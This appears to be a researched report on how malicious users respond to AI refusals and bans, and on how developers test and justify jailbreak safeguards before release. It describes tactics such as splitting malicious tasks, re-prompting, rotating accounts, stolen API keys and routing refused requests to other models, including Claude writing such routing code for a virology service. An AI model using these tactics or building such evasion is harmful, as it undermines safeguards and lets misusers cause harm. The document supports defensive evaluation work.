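The campaign achieved little anyway. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular image on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Those removals probably limited the campaign more than the refusal did, as people who favour defences outside the model would expect.

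### Asking in a different way

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the six cases below, Claude or its filters blocked something, and Anthropic found out how the user responded.

| User | What Claude or its filters blocked | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants | Switched to claims from anonymous sources |
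| Firm selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Material that Claude identified as defamatory | Negotiated milder wording |
| User linked to Chinese police | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | Asked again and got advice naming ten people to target |
| Iranian malware developer | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | Split the work into smaller tasks |
| Developer of an AI service for virologists | Requests about altering a virus | Sent such requests to a competitor's model |
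| Bird flu researcher | High-risk experiments, on the stronger models | Used weaker Claude models for weeks |

None of the six gave up, but Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable, so it would have left out people who quit after one refusal. The two biology cases also differ from the rest because Anthropic doesn't claim the scientists intended harm.

Users often got around refusals with simple methods. The user linked to Chinese police got usable advice by prompting again, and Claude refused the malware developer less consistently once the developer split the work into small pieces. A group in northern Yemen writing guidance software for rockets and missiles also hid its purpose and divided the work between sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. After a test firing apparently failed, the group returned within hours to ask why.

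The most systematic attacker in the report was an AI lab that wanted to train its own model on Claude's hidden reasoning. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the lab then used the techniques that had worked in a much larger operation. Nasr and colleagues wanted developers to test against this kind of adaptive attacker. The lab needed only one working technique, and safeguards that stopped 99.9% of them would still have let about 12 through.

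Other attackers try to prevent refusals from the start. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state posed as a security firm doing defensive tests and gave Claude small tasks that each looked harmless. AI agents carried out most of the attack, and by September 2026 Anthropic was finding the same approach among criminals and lone activists as well as state groups.

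Many malicious users don't need to get around a refusal, because their requests look ordinary. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Its instructions read like those of any role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and for help tidying lists of usernames. A developer would learn nothing about either operation from a jailbreak test.

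### Coming back after a ban

Bans slow people down only if a new account is hard to get. Someone in Bangladesh who was mass-producing fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. In the earlier example, bans held an attacker with one account to a 17% chance of success. Having 29 accounts that the provider can't connect to each other would raise that chance to 99.5%.

The developer of the virologists' service was even harder to remove. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the developer regained access within days and, within weeks, was working from ordinary subscriptions registered under new identities. The Chinese technology company Alibaba was using a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a reserve pool.

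Some attackers use other people's accounts. A business that builds software on Claude has an API key, a kind of password that lets its programs send requests billed to the business. Criminals search public code and apps for keys exposed by mistake, then use them or sell them to resellers who offer cheap access. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys. The activist's software switched between keys so that the malicious requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

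A stolen API key gives the attacker free computing and the good record of the customer it belongs to. If the provider blocks the key, it cuts off an innocent customer, while the attacker moves on to another stolen key. Providers can reduce this risk by looking for sudden changes in a key's usage, but a large customer's traffic may be so varied that a few hundred extra requests don't stand out.

### Moving to another model

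Malicious users often work with several models, usually for the same reasons other users do. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a smaller model to suggest replies for its human staff, and a third model to make profile pictures. A pro-Russian propagandist in OpenAI's February report wrote articles with ChatGPT and apparently made images with Google's Gemini. Neither case shows that anyone switched models because of a refusal.

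The virologists' service is much better evidence, because its developer built switching between models into the software. Requests that Claude would probably refuse went to models with looser safeguards, and an automated test failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, because the developer described the problem as excessive refusals. The scientists using the service might never have known that Claude wouldn't help them.

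Switching models usually puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because the other model may be less capable. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic estimates that they provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than its stronger models would have. The company is judging its own safeguards, but the estimate fits what it knew about the two models' limited skill in biology.

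What malicious users do after a refusal can make a difference to how many attacks succeed. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people a month attempt some attack. Without a model, 2% succeed. With the best unguarded model, 6% do, and with the best guarded model, 10% would if they could get past its safeguards.

| What the 1,000 attackers use | Successful attacks a month |
|---|---|
| The strongest model, with no safeguards | 100 |
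| The best unguarded model, after the strongest refuses | 60 |
| No model at all | 20 |

A developer who assumed that refused users would go without AI would estimate that perfect safeguards prevent 80 attacks a month. The safeguards prevent only 40 if all of those users switch to a less useful model, and none if the other model is equally useful for this attack.

Even without turning to an open-weight model, an attacker may only have to switch to a closed model from a less careful company. FAR.AI's tests found that the cost of jailbreaking leading closed models varied roughly a hundredfold.

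### Who appears in the records

Threat reports cover only the people developers caught, and persistent people are easier to catch. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 malicious users, of whom 900 give up after one try and 100 make 50 tries each. If each refused request carries a 1% chance of a ban, the developer will catch about 9 of those who gave up and 39 of those who persisted. Persistent users will make up about four-fifths of those caught, although they were only a tenth of the total.

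A well-disguised request may never trigger a filter, and a person who switches to a downloaded model leaves no further evidence in the records. The records therefore probably omit the most skilful attackers and many of those who switched. They probably also overstate how many people persist compared with how many give up. Nobody knows how large these errors are.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users stood out less by technical skill than by how well they organised the AI's work. That may be true of attackers in general, but all 832 had been caught, and the safeguards that caught them may be better at detecting some ways of working than others. Studying more banned accounts would not remove any such bias.

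The developer may also see only a small part of an operation. In October 2026, OpenAI described a Russian group that had set up a false think tank in Latin America (*Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-point scale of impact, the highest rating it had given to any operation it disrupted. But the group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the group create campaign material with OpenAI's models, so the group may have used another model or people to create it.

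The best-known figure on dangerous questions has similar gaps. *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation of requests from the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the Journal that most of them were about poisons. A Korean news report on the same investigation, *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”* (이, 2026), adds that some answers were detailed enough for someone with a high-school education to follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't notify the police.

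Hundreds of people is roughly one ChatGPT user in a million, and some of them may have been curious or writing novels. The figure also leaves out anyone OpenAI didn't notice. It is weak evidence of how persistent malicious users are after a refusal, because at least some of these users got an answer and had no reason to try again.

Developers could take a random sample of accounts whose requests their safeguards had blocked, including accounts they never banned, and publish how many sent a similar request in the following month. Companies would have to compare records to find out who had moved to a competitor. They already do this occasionally. For example, Anthropic found a political manipulation campaign in Kenya after OpenAI told it about people who kept returning to ChatGPT.

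### The attacks of autumn 2026

Evidence from the victims' side doesn't depend on which accounts a developer caught. On 24 November, Britain's NCSC reported a "marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents, which had begun in September. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that the attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Both options get around account bans, because an open model may have no account to ban and resold access is in someone else's name.

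The NCSC described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Anthropic similarly found that none of its own cases depended on an entirely new technique. The persistence comes partly from the software, since an agent will keep going for as long as somebody pays for the computing. Tests that assume attackers are as impatient as most people will become less realistic as more attackers use agents.

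Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that rate, October would have had about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the spring level.

Many of those breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count can't show how many, because victims can usually tell that someone broke in but not whether a model helped. One flaw in widely used software can also lead to hundreds of reports, and organisations may report more when breaches are in the news. The eightfold rise is too large to dismiss, but it would be wrong to attribute all of it to AI.

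On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The timing matches the British and Japanese reports, but the warning doesn't establish how many attacks succeeded or how many would have happened without AI.

The three agencies' findings don't show that refusals pushed attackers towards open models. Price alone could explain why attackers chose them, since an agent that runs all night uses a lot of tokens. The reason may not matter much to a developer deciding what its safeguards can achieve, because these attackers are already using other models.

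### What a download takes away

An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately escapes the developer's monitoring and bans. The developer can release a safer version or withdraw the original, but the attacker can keep using the copy they already have.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant in Mali used Claude to write software for a national surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on the intelligence service's own computers and uses local models to write reports on people. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the programming but did not affect the system already in use.

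Running the largest open-weight models privately takes some equipment. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and needs seven graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting them at $2 an hour per card costs $14 an hour, which would deter a teenager but not a criminal gang. A person who can't manage this can pay a hosting company to run the model. The company could then monitor and ban users as a developer would, so safeguards may be more practical at hosting companies than in the weights.

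How much the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI found on cyber tasks matters depends on how hard the attack is. Open models have long been able to write convincing scam messages, so a scammer whom Claude refuses loses almost nothing by switching to one. In July, even GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't break into AISI's hardest simulated network, so an attacker who needs that level of skill can't yet get it by downloading a model.

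### Whether guarding one model is pointless

Some people conclude that strict safeguards on one model only annoy its honest users, because attackers will go elsewhere. This is close to right for scams and propaganda. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT, and a stronger refusal probably would not have changed that.

The argument is much weaker for abilities that only the newest models have. In the invented example, safeguards on the strongest model at first prevent 40 successful attacks a month. If open models close the gap steadily over five months, the safeguards prevent about 100 attacks in total. After that, guarding the old model achieves nothing. But by then the developer has probably released a better model, and guarding that one delays attackers' access to the next set of abilities. Each delay adds to the preparation time that AISI calls an adaptation buffer.

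Some evidence suggests that attackers care about the difference between open and closed models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed, and used the same infrastructure to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Someone who thought open models were just as good wouldn't have gone to this trouble.

Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the period it reviewed. This is limited evidence that attackers aren't misusing them. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so the review covers less than three months of its use, and the attackers who got past its safeguards most skilfully would be the hardest to find.

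Safeguards delay attackers only on the subjects they cover. In about an hour, a customer of one reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic concluded that filters can't identify a user's intentions in advanced biology, and that developers should offer the strongest biological abilities only to vetted users.

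Competitors can also shorten the delay through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which used the results to help train its Qwen models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to object, but it also reports that in its own experiments, distillation helped a model gain dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity even when the copied answers contained little about either subject. Refusing harmful requests can't prevent that, because almost all the requests are harmless.

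## Which attacker a safeguard must withstand before release

Whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release depends on which attackers they must stop. In practice, companies decide this themselves, with advice from government testers. In June 2026, the US government intervened after Anthropic had made its choice and released a model.

### The Institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute recommends that developers evaluate their safeguards in five steps.

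1. State what the safeguards must do. A usage rule such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from doing so. AISI also advises developers to name the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they are making.
2. List the safeguards, including the ones that will keep the others effective over time. A developer can withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the people involved.
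3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can come from experts attacking the whole system or one part of it, from static tests, or from automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather the evidence or check what the developer has gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear after release and testing methods will improve.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify release. AISI would like developers to show this justification to outside critics and publish a version of it, with redactions if necessary.

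Naming the attacker before testing keeps a developer from looking at the results and then choosing an attacker its safeguards happen to stop. It also makes the requirement achievable. A rule that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks literally covers every user, including a foreign intelligence service, and no existing safeguard could meet it.

The five steps don't specify which attacker to name or how much evidence is enough. A developer could follow every step by naming an attacker with little skill or motivation and showing that its filters stop that attacker. The principles also don't cover the theft of a model's weights, which would let an attacker avoid most of the safeguards.

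### From testers' hours to successful attacks

AISI then helped write an example of how a developer could reach the final decision. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that wants to show that its model adds less than a set amount of expected harm. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one of several possible approaches.

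The attacker in the example is a "novice" who works alone, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt means spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A budget near that limit would cover FAR.AI's lower bound of about $14,200 for the cost of finding a universal jailbreak on the best-guarded models by random search.

The developer first asks experts to write harmful requests that represent what the attacker would need. Paid testers then try to get useful answers to them, in any order and with any wording, and the developer records how many requests each tester has completed over time. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards.

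Clymer and colleagues pay close attention to the testers' motives. Testers shouldn't own shares in the developer, since a successful attack could delay a profitable release. Testers get bonuses for breaking the safeguards, and the developer drops contractors who do much worse than their peers.

Bans need separate treatment because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when a real user would have lost one, and adds the time needed to replace it to the time spent testing. A second team measures the replacement time by trying to get around the identity checks. If a tester works for 40 hours and would have lost five accounts, each taking 10 hours to replace, the recorded total is 90 hours.

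AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 was a less formal version of this. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI attacked the biology safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 with account bans switched off and reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities. Late in the testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI expected that a real attacker would probably be banned before finding one. Nobody converted those warnings into hours, as the safety case would require.

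### How delay reduces the estimate

The next step turns the testers' time into an estimate of risk. If an attacker needs *r* requests, makes *Q* of them a day with an unguarded model, and needs *E* extra days to get past the safeguards, then

chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E* days, guarded = chance of success after *r*/*Q* days, unguarded

For example, an attacker making three requests a day needs 30 days to make 90 requests. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, an attacker has the same chance of success after 90 days with the guarded model as after 30 days with an unguarded one. Many attackers will have given up before day 90.

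The developer combines this with estimates of how many people will try in a year and how long they will keep going, which gives the expected number of successes. Multiplying that number by the damage from one success gives the expected harm. The marginal risk is this harm minus the harm expected without the model.

In the following example, every number is invented. Each day of progress with the guarded model costs two extra days of evading safeguards.

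| Days an attacker will spend | Attackers a year | Chance with no model | Chance with unguarded model | Chance with guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90 | 25 | 0.4% | 4% | 1% |
| 180 | 5 | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.27 | 2.10 | 0.47 |

The least patient attackers make only ten days' progress with the guarded model, so they do just as well without it. The safeguards reduce the model's contribution from 1.83 successful attacks a year to 0.20. A developer whose limit was 0.25 a year could release the model.

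Now suppose that all 100 attackers would keep going for 180 days. The guarded model would add one successful attack a year, five times as many as before and well over the limit, although the testers' results would be the same. Testers can measure how long it takes to get past a safeguard, but not how long real attackers will persist. Clymer and colleagues would survey experts to estimate this, but the experts would have little evidence to use because the data from banned accounts is so incomplete.

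### A month to respond

The developer in the example follows three policies. It doesn't release a model whose estimated risk is above the limit. After release, it keeps paying testers to look for jailbreaks, including ones for sale on black markets. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, it has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because most attackers still had weeks or months of work left.

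That simulation assumes that a leaked jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. The main model assumes that attempts are independent and that an AI model helps only by saving time. The second assumption is false if the AI model can do something the attacker could never have done alone. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. They describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

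They also say the argument is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm or when the harm comes quickly. Both conditions now apply to cyberattacks. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of about 15 hours to break into AISI's hardest simulated network. If someone published a jailbreak that unlocked that ability, a repair three weeks later would meet the example's deadline but come far too late. A deadline of a month is easier to defend for biology, where an attacker may need months in a laboratory.

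### The attackers in company policies

Companies decide most releases using their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, is the most specific about attackers. Its standard gets stricter as models become more capable.

| Company | When the standard applies | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | "individual users and relatively small teams" |
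| Anthropic | The model can replace the rare experts needed to create new ones | "even well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" |
| Anthropic | The model can automate or greatly speed up top-level research | "including those backed by top-tier states" |
| OpenAI | The model reaches High capability | Risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
| Google DeepMind | The company argues that release is safe | Misuse risk is "tolerably low" |

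Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a team is a far stronger attacker than the novice with $30,000 in the safety case.

In all three Anthropic rows, the developer must make a strong argument that these people won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The standard assumes a strong attacker, but it is based on how much risk the model adds. The developer could therefore still pass if a state jailbroke the model to make a particular weapon, as long as the state could already make that weapon and the model added little.

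These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them on its own. Its March 2025 policy required it to check before release that safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For known weapons, it expects to meet the recommended standard but can't guarantee it against "continually adaptive attackers". It commits more firmly to keeping filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. An outsider could in principle test that, but a fixed minimum becomes less demanding as attackers improve.

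OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, bases its general standard on an outcome and doesn't specify an attacker. OpenAI won't deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and it applies the same requirement during development for Critical capability. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse. This criticism of the general standard is fair, although OpenAI does name attackers when it applies the standard to biology.

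In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, after concluding that Astra might have Critical cyber capability and after another unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in September. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This makes it harder to sort attackers by skill, because a novice with a working jailbreak could do much of what once required an expert team.

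Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes two kinds of safety case. A developer can argue either that the model isn't capable enough to pose a serious risk, or that it is but safeguards control that risk. Only the second kind requires the developer to show how the safeguards would hold up against an attacker.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, but companies define and justify the level of risk they accept. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit the code and a Californian law on advanced AI. The framework notes that a separate, older OpenAI document may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. A company can therefore use a different definition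 of catastrophic risk for its own decisions than it uses for regulators.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were one model with two levels of safeguards, as were the later 5.1 versions. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality at once, so it disabled both models for everyone.

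The letter gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), released the same evening, says the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, but that Anthropic had so far received only verbal evidence of it. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

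Anthropic later said the method came from a report by researchers at Amazon. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

Administration officials maintained that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

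The Commerce Department's formal statements are less specific. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, referring to "diversion risks". In export control, diversion means a product reaching someone the government doesn't want to have it. He used the same phrase when he withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

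In July, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, for the reason. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." He pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body, as the place where such assessments happen.

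A jailbreak report probably prompted the directive, since Anthropic and administration officials both connect the two. But the department hasn't publicly confirmed this, and Kessler's answer would fit a jailbreak, a broader worry about foreign access, or both. The directive is also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian nurse could not. That may only mean that export law was the quickest tool available.

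### Whether one jailbreak should stop a release

If Anthropic's tests are right, this jailbreak added almost no risk, because anyone could have got the same help from a weaker model. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It was defending its own product, but others can easily check the factual part of its case, and it named eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration.

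A supporter of the directive could reply that the first jailbreak matters mainly for what it suggests about later ones. Somebody got past the safeguards within days of release, so more persistent people might unlock something worse. AISI found a jailbreak within a few hours, which gives this argument some support.

But the way the dispute ended doesn't fit that argument well. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. This fixes one known weakness but provides little evidence about unknown ones. Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those promises may have mattered more than the classifier. The department hasn't published a measure of robustness that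 Fable 5 failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June, so other developers can't tell from the case what standard they would have to meet.

The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google would account for how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, and how broad, easy to use and easy to discover it is. Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would add very little to existing tools, whatever its scores on the other criteria. An agreed scale would have helped both sides argue more precisely. It would still need a threshold for stopping a release, and companies that sell models have an interest in setting that threshold high.

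The procedure also drew criticism. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, said the order appeared to be "a significant new application" of export-control powers to AI. Kessler told Congress that the kind of letter used for the order didn't need the review by several departments that an export licence goes through. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

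A June executive order offers a voluntary alternative in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they didn't take part, which makes the arrangement sound less voluntary. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

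### Release to vetted users only

If a model's safeguards can't yet stop the attackers who matter, its developer can still release it to vetted users only. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to help them secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It took the same approach with Mythos 5. Vetted users can have fewer restrictions because the developer relies on its choice of users, instead of on refusals, to prevent misuse.

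If only vetted users can access a model, an attacker has to pass the vetting, steal an approved user's account, recruit an insider or steal the weights. Organisations have more experience with these security problems than with jailbreaks. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed every time.

But a long list of approved users brings back some of the risk. Suppose 100 organisations each give 100 employees access, and attackers take over one account in 1,000 each year. They would gain ten accounts a year, each with looser safeguards than the public gets. The developer therefore still needs to monitor vetted users, and it can do so more closely than it could monitor a billion people because it knows who they are and roughly what they should be doing.

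The larger harm is to defenders who aren't on the list. A hospital or small software firm may need as much help finding flaws in its systems as a large bank does, but it is less likely to know anyone at an AI company. Axios reported that the June shutdown had also weakened the cyber capabilities of allied countries. The government decided who was on the list for the limited return of Mythos 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

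Like other safeguards, restricting a model to approved organisations only gains time until open-weight models catch up. The restriction is most useful if those organisations spend that time fixing software that everyone uses, because a hospital without access to the model then benefits too.

### Three attackers, one model

The table below sets out a threat model for a hosted model that could help someone break into a company's network. All figures are illustrative.

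| | Curious novice | Skilled criminal group | State team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ordinary chat account | Chat accounts, programming interface, stolen keys | All of these, plus possible insiders or stolen weights |
| Knowledge | Jailbreaks posted online | Published research and jailbreaks traded privately | Detailed knowledge of how the safeguards work |
| Time | 1 week, 10 hours in total | 12 weeks, 3 people full-time | 52 weeks, 20 people full-time |
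| Money | $100 | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Accounts | 2 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Response to a ban | Tries once more, then stops | Moves to another account the same day | Has spares ready and changes its behaviour to avoid detection |
| Test that could stand in | Recruited novices using public jailbreaks on the live product | Paid experts with automated tools, working for weeks, with time added for bans | Government experts with inside information, working for months, plus a separate attempt to steal the weights |

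These budgets show how much testing each attacker would call for. The novice has 10 hours, the criminal group 1,440 and the state team 41,600. Suppose that an attacker is equally likely to find a universal jailbreak in any hour of work, and that it takes *m* hours on average. The chance of finding one within *h* hours is then

1 − e^(−*h*/*m*)

If breaking the safeguard takes 1,440 hours on average, the same as the criminal group's whole budget, the group still has a 63% chance of success. To keep an attacker's chance down to 5%, the average has to be about 20 times the attacker's budget. To show that with 95% confidence, testers must work for about three times that average without breaking the safeguard.

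| | Attacker's hours | Average needed for a 5% chance | Testing needed, with no jailbreak found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious novice | 10 | 195 | About 580 hours |
| Skilled criminal group | 1,440 | 28,000 | About 84,000 hours |
| State team | 41,600 | 811,000 | About 2.4 million hours |

This assumes the attackers are as good as the testers. Real novices are much worse, so a few hundred hours of expert testing would be more than enough to rule out novices getting past the safeguard. The thousands of hours testers spent on Fable 5 before release are strong evidence about the novice, but far fewer than the table requires for the criminal group.

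Giving testers inside information can close some of the gap. If seeing the safeguards' design and the monitor's reasoning makes them ten times as fast as outsiders, they would need about 8,400 hours to test against the criminal group. That is expensive, but feasible for a large company. The developer would first have to measure the speed-up, for example by giving only half of its testers the inside information.

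Bans can help as much as a stronger filter. Suppose finding a jailbreak still takes 1,440 hours on average, but the attacker loses one account an hour to bans. The criminal group runs out of accounts after 200 hours, and its chance of success falls from 63% to 13%. Without bans, the developer would have to make the jailbreak about seven times as hard to find to get the same reduction. The state team, with 5,000 accounts, would still have a 97% chance of success.

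No developer can run 2.4 million hours of expert testing before a release, and even that would not cover stolen weights. Anthropic recommends that safeguards on models that automate research withstand even users backed by top-tier states, so a developer would need more than failed jailbreaks to show that its safeguards do. It could limit the model to vetted users and protect the weights well enough that a state would struggle to steal them. It could also argue that the model adds little for a state that already has comparable ones, although that argument gets weaker the further ahead the developer's model is.
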